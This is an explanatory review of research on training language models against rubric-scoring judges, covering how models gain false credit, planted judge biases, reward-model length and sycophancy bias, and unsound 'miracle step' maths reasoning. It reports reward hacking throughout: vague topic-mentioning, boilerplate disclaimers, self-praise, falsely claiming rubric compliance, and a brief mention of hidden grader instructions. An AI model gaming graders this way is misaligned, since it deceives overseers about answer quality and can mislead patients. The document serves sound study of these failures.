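Students adapt to the criteria used to assess them. Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as learning?*, studied colleges, workplace training and adult education in Britain. Clear criteria helped teachers coach students and raised achievement, but they also encouraged students to treat assessment as boxes to tick. Torrance concluded that "criteria compliance" was replacing learning. Criteria were already common in these settings, so the study doesn't show what the same students would have learned without them.

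In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing specialists, linguists and software experts to try to fool e-rater, a program that scores essays from measurable features of the text. According to a summary by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, human readers came within a point of each other on 92% of these essays, while e-rater came within a point of the readers on 65%. E-rater scored essays too high more often than too low. Some essays that readers scored very low got e-rater's top score of 6 by repeating whole paragraphs or using key phrases from the question.

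The test's developer responded with software that flags essays of this kind (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), but the gaming continued. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that writes incoherent essays full of the features scoring engines reward. These essays also earned high scores until researchers built a detector for them. Modern language models interpret text far better than e-rater did and would be less likely to reward a repeated paragraph. But a model in training gets feedback on every attempt, so it can practice far more than the contestants could in 2001.

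Aiming at a rubric can also help people learn. Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and Self-Efficacy*, combined many classroom studies and found that rubrics improved students' performance by about 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Where researchers graded the final work with the same rubric, some of the gain may come from compliance rather than learning. Even so, a student who adds evidence to an essay to meet the rubric has usually improved the essay.

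Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, found that teachers in the most successful studies explained the rubric and how to use it, and that students produced work, got feedback or assessed themselves, and then revised. A model trained on a rubric score usually gets only the number, with no explanation of what a criterion is for, so the training does not distinguish an answer that serves the criterion's purpose from one that only satisfies its wording.

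### Two ways to raise the score

A model can gain undeserved points from either of the weaknesses that Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish, a judge that passes unmet criteria and a rubric with gaps. Let S be the judge's score, R the score a perfect judge would give with the same rubric, and Q the quality of the work on the same scale. Then

$$S - Q = (S - R) + (R - Q)$$

Fooling the judge increases S − R, and exploiting gaps in the rubric increases R − Q. Suppose a doctor thinks the long answer with two false claims deserves 0.4. With equal weights, even a perfect judge would give it 0.9, so gaps in the rubric inflate the score by 0.5. If the actual judge misses the false claims and gives it 1.0, its error adds another 0.1.

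A judge's ordinary mistakes can lead a model to game a rubric, even without any intention to deceive. Suppose only 1% of a model's answers meet a difficult criterion, and the judge passes all of them but also passes 5% of the rest. For every 100 answers, it passes one that deserves it and about five that don't, so only 17% of the passes are correct. Training then mostly reinforces answers that don't meet the criterion. If half of the answers met it, 95% of the same judge's passes would be correct. Gaming is therefore most likely to start on the criteria that a model meets least often, especially if the wrongly passed answers share a feature that the model can learn to repeat.

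A much cruder way to fool a grader is to hide instructions in an answer that tell the grader how to score it. Nagl cites tests in which this succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders.

Researchers need different tests for the two problems. To estimate S − R, they can give the trained model's answers to a reference panel of stronger judges that apply the same rubric but play no part in training. If the training judge's scores rise and the panel's do not, the model has probably learned to exploit the judge. Researchers can't use the panel to estimate R − Q, because its members use the same rubric. For that, someone has to compare the answers without the rubric, ideally experts who can recognize a serious error that no criterion covers.

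## What do models learn when they are trained against rubrics?

Models trained against rubrics learn to meet more of the criteria, but also to earn points for criteria they have not met and to neglect qualities the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured all three effects, first by checking the training judge against a reference panel and then by removing the rubric.

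They used GRPO, as Gunjal and colleagues did, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own machine-written rubric. For each subject, they did two runs that differed only in the training judge, which was the weaker GPT-4o-mini in one and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed the reference panel. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The two judges' scores were closer when the researchers compared them with human experts on a separate set of answers. On macro-F1, the measure used for HealthBench's grader, the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong judge scored about 80 in both,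 similar to the panel members' scores.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

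Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members reject only the one with weight 3. The false credit rate is 3/10, or 30%. If the panel members disagree about a criterion, it does not count as false credit, which keeps the estimate low.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with versions of Qwen2.5 two and four times as large, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

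A rate of 65% covers only recent gains, so it does not mean that 65% of the model's points were false. The rate can also rise without new exploitation, because once a model stops improving, few of its new credits are genuine and the judge's ordinary mistakes make up more of them. But the weak judge's scores kept rising until or almost until the end of training, while the panel's scores peaked earlier and then slipped, so false credit must have accumulated.

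HealthBench provides a check with different questions and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The table shows scores out of 100 for the two medical runs.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.43 | 21.43 | 0 |
| 100 | 25.45 | 26.60 | 1.15 |
| 200 | 29.25 | 30.29 | 1.04 |
| 300 | 28.20 | 31.73 | 3.53 |
| 450 | 27.73 | 31.59 | 3.86 |

The model trained with the weak judge reached its highest score on a human-written rubric at step 200, then lost about a fifth of its gain because training continued too long. It still finished more than six points above its starting score.

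### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and described what the training judge had failed to enforce. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size.

In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. For example, a criterion might require an answer to tell the patient to stop taking ibuprofen and see a doctor the same day. An answer that only says to stop the ibuprofen should fail, but the judge passes it.

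In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something missing from the answer. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to state that a rash may be an allergic reaction to a new antibiotic, but the answer only tells the patient to stop the antibiotic and call the clinic. The judge fills in the reason, as a doctor could, and gives credit even though the patient was never told it.

In the remaining 29%, the judge checked whether the answer mentioned the topic instead of whether it made the required claim. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to say that a vaccine should be given in the third trimester, the judge might accept an answer that says only that vaccination is important during pregnancy.

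The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of mistake were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses in how models check rubrics. This is plausible, though GPT-5.4 wrote all the descriptions of the mistakes and was also on the panel, so it may have described different mistakes in similar terms.

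All three kinds reward vagueness. A model can get credit from a careless judge across many questions by mentioning every relevant topic without committing to the exact claim. This exploitation is hard to notice by reading a few answers because the model doesn't have to learn a bizarre trick.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

To look for gaps in the rubrics, the researchers compared the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained by the strong judge. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

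The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall, without using the rubrics. The table gives their average ratings and the results of the same comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Original, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
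| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The balance of the rubrics may explain this. In an automatic classification of 12,956 criteria, presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria only 8.6%, close to the nine-to-one rubric in the previous section's example. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

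Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can meet such criteria with boilerplate instead of real reasoning about safety. The table fits this reading, since the safety rating did not rise on the training-style questions and barely changed on HealthBench.

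The decline was smaller on HealthBench. Judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the 718 questions where judging with and without a rubric each produced a majority winner. The trained model's answers grew less on these questions, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times. The reversal is therefore strongest on questions like those used in training, and a test on other material could understate it.

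Judge errors also contributed to the loss of quality, which was smaller with a stronger judge but didn't disappear. In a comparison by GPT-5.4 alone, the overall medical rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. The science rating fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### How much the reversal proves

The explanation based on presence criteria rests on correlations. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims. But the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met, so longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the balance of the rubric and train again, which would be necessary to show that the balance caused the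 decline. They also trained only once for each combination of subject and judge, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

The judgments without the rubric were not purely holistic either, because the instructions defined the five qualities, called for special attention to false claims, and ranked a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This advice is sensible, but it tells the judges how to weigh accuracy against completeness, which is the trade-off the experiment is about. Other judges might have given more weight to completeness.

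The panel's verdicts can't be treated as ground truth either. Its models may be biased against long answers of this kind, and no doctors compared the two sets. A patient might prefer the short answer, while a clinician preparing for a difficult case might want the long one. But the same judges reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so a rising rubric score is not enough to show that a model's answers are getting better.

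### A warning signal from the model itself

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the trained model's own prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. Then they calculate how likely the same model would have been to write those answers with only the question in its prompt. They call the result the self-internalization gap:

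$$\text{gap} = \text{average log-probability per token without the rubric} - \text{average with the rubric}$$

A token is a word or part of a word. A gap of −0.2, for instance, means that a typical token is about 82% as likely without the rubric as with it, since e^(−0.2) is 0.82. As the gap approaches zero, the model's ordinary answers become more like the ones it would write if it could see the rubric.

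The gap followed the panel's scores closely in every run, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. With a weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's own score did not reveal this peak. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training judge's score was highest. The gap works as a signal for when to stop training, but the losses it would have prevented on this measure were small.

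Its larger limitation is that it compares the model with the rubric. If the rubric rewards long, cluttered answers, a model that learns to write them will close the gap. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing through the last checkpoint, but the judges without the rubric preferred the original model to that checkpoint.

The same measurements show that much of the training consisted of learning what rubrics usually require. The panel gave the untrained model 75% of the medical points when the rubric was in its prompt, but 25% when it saw only the question. Training with the weak judge never raised the question-only score above 38%. The model could already write most of what the criteria required, so without the rubric it mainly had to guess which facts, caveats and headings would earn points.

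### Planting a bias in the judge

With a real judge, researchers can't know in advance which mistakes a model will learn to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the mistakes themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric and another checks for an irrelevant feature. The reward is

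$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The model in training receives only the total, but the researchers see both parts. If the total rises while the rubric score stalls or falls, they know why.

They trained Qwen3-4B separately on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, with a bonus for one of four features in each run: particular words, phrases of blessing or reassurance, self-praise, or a fixed three-part format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessing or reassurance on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because answers with those features were too rare there for training to reinforce.

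| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often a feature appeared in good answers and in poor ones during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so the rubric score discouraged it and the model took much longer to adopt it. Features that were more common in good answers spread early. The experiment included only six runs with one small model, but the model adopted the features in the same order when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

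In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found something similar with judges of mathematics answers. When they multiplied how often a model produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted it, the flaw with the highest product was the first one the model exploited.

Exploiting the bonus left the models worse at the task than ordinary training did. After ordinary training on HealthBench, Qwen3-4B's score on the benchmark rose from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1, and with the bonus for particular words it rose only to 44.4. The bonus was half of a full rubric score, which is probably larger than most natural biases. The experiment therefore shows how a model finds and exploits a judge's bias, but not how much damage ordinary judges cause.

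Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking without seeing the separate scores. In the six hacked runs, the better version of the agent placed the start an average of 20 steps away from the reference step. General coding agents also usually detected a problem, but located its start less precisely.

### Can a cheap judge be good enough?

Using a weak judge did not seem to make much difference in another large experiment. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on HealthBench. They also trained the largest, with 8 billion parameters, on legal and financial questions from PRBench, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics. They screened 52 candidate judges and used 12 for training. Three frontier models not used in training then graded the trained models' answers to new questions,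 using the rubrics for those questions.

The table shows results on HealthBench's hard questions for the largest and smallest models. Agreement is the judge's F1 score against the frontier models, which is high only if the judge marks as met most of the criteria that the frontier models do, and few others. Scores are out of 100.

| Training judge | Agreement | Largest model's score | Smallest model's score |
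|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 16 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 34 | 26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 28 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 34 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 8 | 6 |
| Mistral 4 small | 0.60 | 27 | 20 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 21 | 3 |

Averaged over the three subjects, the largest model scored 1 point lower with Gemma 4 26B than with the best judge tested. It achieved 95% of the available improvement, and grading cost 98.8% less than it would have with the frontier models. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy cut grading costs by 99.7% and lowered scores by 2.7 points on average. On the full mix of HealthBench questions, this rule lowered scores by 6.2 points and achieved less than half of the available improvement.

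Some judges harmed the models they trained. When LFM2 24B trained the smallest model, its average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Qwen3 8B ruined all three models even though its agreement was as high as Gemma 4 26B's, and the researchers could not explain why. Across all the runs, agreement predicted part of the difference between judges. It was useful for spotting very bad judges, but poor for ranking the others or ruling out a collapse.

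The title's claim is therefore too broad, though Plesner and colleagues warn in the text that judges are not interchangeable. They did not repeat runs under controlled conditions, so differences of one to three points may be partly due to chance.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

The conclusions may differ because the judges made different kinds of errors. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones at random, so the model can't influence which errors the judge makes. Good answers then receive an average reward of 0.9 and bad ones 0.2. The difference is 0.7, instead of 1 with a perfect judge, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

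In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors in the reward with errors that a model can trigger. They trained models to add long decimal numbers, a task where the correct reward is always known. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. Rejecting every answer in English also only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

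*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in training, reports what happened when a grader approved every answer that contained a certain word. Accuracy was 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct reasoning and added the word, but it stopped improving once every answer earned full reward. With "python", it wrote imitation code with made-up results. The initial error rate did not predict the damage. In one test, researchers narrowed the range of wrong answers that the grader accepted, and the outcome got worse because all the remaining errors were on the same side of the correct answer.

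This largely explains why studies with random errors are more optimistic. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an earlier study from Plesner's group, randomly corrupted programming test results in its controlled experiments. The paper acknowledges that these experiments do not represent a judge's persistent blind spots. Mahmoud's false credits are such blind spots, since the same three patterns appeared throughout training.

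But it can't fully explain the difference between Mahmoud and Plesner, because both used real judges with their natural errors. Plesner's judges may have made fewer exploitable errors, but the researchers did not measure this.

### Where the two studies agree

Part of the disagreement comes from treating cheap judges as weak ones. GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge in Mahmoud's experiments. In Plesner's experiments, it agreed with the frontier models on 82% of criteria from hard HealthBench questions, and the much cheaper Gemma 4 26B agreed on 79%. Plesner's twelve judges did not include GPT-4o-mini, Mahmoud's weak judge. Many of Plesner's cheap judges may therefore have been closer to Mahmoud's strong judge than to the weak one.

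The training also differed in length. Plesner's HealthBench runs lasted about 100 steps, or roughly 96,000 answers, and the PRBench results come from about step 50. Each of Mahmoud's medical runs went through 12,519 questions five times with 16 answers each, or about a million answers. After 100 steps, the model trained with Mahmoud's weak judge scored only 1.15 points below the one trained with the strong judge on HealthBench, within the 1 to 3 points that Plesner and colleagues report. The gap widened only after step 200. Steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, because batch sizes and other settings differed, but Plesner and colleagues could easily have stopped before the harm appeared. They say that their results may not hold for longer training.

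The most important difference between the studies is what they measured. Plesner and colleagues graded the trained models on new questions, but with rubrics from the same benchmarks as the training rubrics. They could therefore detect whether models exploited the judge, but not whether they exploited gaps that both sets of rubrics share. By that standard, training with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge also worked fairly well, since even at the end it gave about 60% of the strong judge's best improvement on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues found the larger loss of quality only when they removed the rubric, which Plesner and colleagues did not do.

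Plesner's models show signs of a similar change. With every training judge, answers on PRBench grew from around 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of a model's answers. The researchers note that they can't tell useful detail from padding, and that they did not test for reward hacking.

Both studies also rely on frontier models to decide which answers are good, and a model in training may learn to fool those too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before answering produced better models than judges that don't. But with enough training, even the small Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. If scores from both the training judge and the reference panel rise, the answers may have improved, or the model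 may have learned to fool both. People have to read the trained models' answers to tell which, but the human checks in Mahmoud's and Plesner's studies covered only the grading of individual criteria.

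## Is a rubric harder to game than an overall score?

A rubric is sometimes harder to game than an overall score, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that rubrics train better models. A developer who gives up rubrics needs another reward, such as a learned preference score, a judge's overall score or a check of the final answer, and models can game those too.

### Learned reward models

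Before rubrics became common, developers usually trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The model learned to predict which answer people would prefer and gave each answer a single score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when training pushes that score too far. Human judges would have had to provide a huge number of ratings, so the researchers used one "gold" reward model in their place and trained other reward models on its choices. When they optimized answers to score well on one of these other models, the gold score rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

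Length was the best-known exploit. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between the length of 4,000 answers and the scores a reward model gave them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that this bias persists in current reward models, and that training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the human data. It also cites an experiment in which models won more human approval by learning to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, while their correctness barely changed.

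Reward models learn to favor flattery in a similar way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people tend to choose answers that accept their premises, the reward model learns that agreement is good. Training then makes a model more sycophantic if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, though much less in the four newer ones.

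The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a single score compresses too much, so a model can raise it through shallow features, and that explicit criteria leave fewer loopholes. But rubric results are also combined into a single number before they reach the model, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. A rubric also doesn't remove the judge's biases, which Wang and colleagues say include a preference for long, flattering or self-certifying answers.

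### Against a judge's overall score

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a judge that gave each answer one overall score from 1 to 10. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had when rating answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric | 32.0% |
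| A model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric added about 8 points without a reference answer and about 4 with one. The larger gain did not require a knowledgeable rubric writer. Rubrics written by GPT-4o-mini, which was also the training judge, led to a score of 32.7%, and rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9%.

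However, the test favored rubrics, because HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, but that could have helped all five models, while the format helped only those trained with a rubric. The format can affect the result, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that a panel could prefer a trained model when judging with the rubric and the original model when judging without it. On multiple-choice science questions, which are a more independent test, the rubric reward beat the plain rating by at most 7% in relative terms, or a few percentage points, and beat the rating with a reference answer by less.

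The advantage also varied with the judge. In a separate comparison, the rubric improved the trained model's score by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but by only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge and 0.8 points with a 32-billion-parameter judge.

The rubric rows in the table all come from the version with one overall rating, so they are better evidence for using written criteria than for scoring each criterion separately. Gunjal and colleagues also didn't report how quality changed under prolonged training, so they showed that the rubric was a better reward but not that it was harder to game.

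### The same judge with and without a checklist

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with overall scores more directly in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations, showed Qwen2.5-72B answers of varying quality to each one, and had it write a checklist for each instruction. The same model then scored pairs of answers on every item, with help from small programs on items that code could check. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, then repeated the training with two learned reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with overall scores from the 72B judge.

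| Source of the preferences | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge's overall score | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The IFEval column shows the share of prompts for which the answer met every instruction under strict checking, and the AlpacaEval column is adjusted for length. The first three benchmarks test whether an answer follows explicit instructions, which is what a checklist rewards. The last two measure which answer a judge prefers overall, and Skywork did best on them. Each kind of reward did best on the tests that most resemble it, so the paper's title is too strong.

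The comparison with the judge's overall score is more convincing, since the checklist did better on all five benchmarks with the same judge and the same instructions. A program grades IFEval, so at least that score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. The small programs don't explain the whole advantage, because the checklist still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them.

One example suggests why the overall score did badly. The task was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One answer was correct and another was a jumble of several languages. The judge gave both 100 when it scored them overall, but when it used the checklist, it gave the correct answer 95 and the jumble 0.

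The learned reward models picked the preferred answer more often than the checklist did on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but models trained with the reward models scored lower on the instruction benchmarks than models trained with the checklist.

The checklist was still gameable. In early runs, some models wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a criterion to every checklist that required a direct response without excess or off-topic material. They also chose the training pairs in advance from the original model's answers. A model trained this way can't keep trying new answers against the judge, as it can with GRPO, so it had much less opportunity to game the checklist than the models in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

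### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why a reward can work at first and then fail. Training usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If an answer's reward is r and the size of the penalty is β, the ideal result is

$$\text{new probability} \;\propto\; \text{original probability} \times e^{\,r/\beta}$$

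With a small penalty, the model ends up writing only the answers with the highest rewards. Mistakes in ranking the best answers therefore determine what it writes, while mistakes in ranking poor ones hardly matter.

For example, rank the original model's answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and suppose a reward gets the order of one half backwards. The formula gives the average true rank of the answers after training:

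| Strength of training (1/β) | Order correct | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

In the last column, quality rises and then falls, as it did for Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

A model rarely writes excellent answers, so examples of them have to come from stronger models. Zhang and colleagues argue that a learned reward model may then reward those models' style, which a rubric can leave out. But rubrics often fail to separate good answers from excellent ones. In one case, two answers about a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then revised the rubric to tell them apart, partly by requiring urgent imaging, and the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

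The researchers used different rewards to train Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical questions. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Reward | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 26.8% | 30.4 |
| Learned reward model, with a stronger model's answers added | 30.7% | 30.3 |
| First-draft rubrics | 21.7% | 30.0 |
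| Rubrics refined on answers from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

First-draft rubrics did no better than the learned reward model, even on HealthBench, where a rubric should have an advantage. The refined rubrics did better on both measures, but they drew on more strong answers than either reward model. Other teams have trained reward models on up to 20 million examples, and a model like that might have narrowed the gap. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the preferences for the reward models and chose the winners, so the win rates measure how well each method conveyed GPT-4.1's preferences, not whether people would agree with them.

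In longer training runs, models trained on first-draft rubrics, or on rubrics refined with only one pair of answers, peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on the fully refined rubrics declined much later. This is good evidence that better rubrics take longer to over-optimize. But the long runs did not include a learned reward model, so we can't conclude from them that rubrics in general take longer to over-optimize than reward models. The first-draft rubrics failed in much the same way as reward models do.

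### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Rewarding only correct final answers in mathematics keeps a judge's taste out of the reward, but it ignores how the model reached the answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model learns from this reward. In one example, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, checked it for one number and declared it the only solution. The researchers call a jump to the answer like this a miracle step.

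The model had probably memorized many of the answers, and a reward for correct answers is the same whether the model recalls an answer or works it out. When the researchers made it answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws.

The researchers then replaced this reward with rubrics for the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem, with criteria such as justifying every step, and the researchers trained a small reward model to score solutions against these rubrics. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward and counted the flaws in solutions that reached the correct answer.

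| Flaw | Reward for the answer | Reward from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Operation used without checking that it is allowed | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Mistake that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The last flaw became more common, probably because the rubric-trained model wrote out more of its reasoning and so had more chances to slip.

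The researchers also gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and had Gemini check the reasoning. The rubric-trained model found at least one sound solution for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the other model. The competition has only 30 problems, but the gap is large, and the rubric-trained model also did better on three other benchmarks.

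The counts in the table probably overstate the improvement, because they leave out solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. Any flawed solution that got past the rubric would be among them, and the rubric-trained model had learned to earn full marks. The drop in miracle steps is probably real, because an unexplained jump is hard to miss when the rubric has a criterion against it. But in a sample that people checked, 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) from the answer-trained model rested on flawed reasoning, compared with 153 of 457 (33%) from the rubric-trained model, a difference that could be due to chance.

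Mang and colleagues also did not test Gemini as a scorer without a rubric, so they can't separate the value of the rubric from Gemini's skill at mathematics. Still, a reward that checks the reasoning blocked an easy shortcut that the final-answer reward allowed. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which combining the two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone.

Rewarding written reasoning creates a new way to game the score, though. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly stated that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they left out the derivation the user had asked for. The judge sometimes gave these answers high scores.

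Final-answer checks are also less secure when a language model does the checking. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted any answer written outside the required box, and a model began exploiting it after being rewarded for about 300 such answers. Another model produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge.

### What human experts preferred

The best human evidence comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They had a model extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for a good plan to reach each goal. They then trained Qwen3-30B to write plans, which a frozen copy of the same model judged. Only the judge saw the criteria.

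Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's.

| Question | Experts choosing the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| More thorough investigation | 72.5% |
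| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The study compared the rubric-trained model with the untrained model, so it can't show that a rubric is harder to game than another reward. But it shows that experts can find rubric-trained answers more useful overall, so the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found looks avoidable.

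Two precautions may explain the difference. Plans grew much longer in early experiments, so Goel and colleagues penalized any plan over 750 words. They also compared the judge's scores with those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. After about 120 steps, the judge's scores kept rising but Claude's no longer kept pace, so they used the model from step 100.

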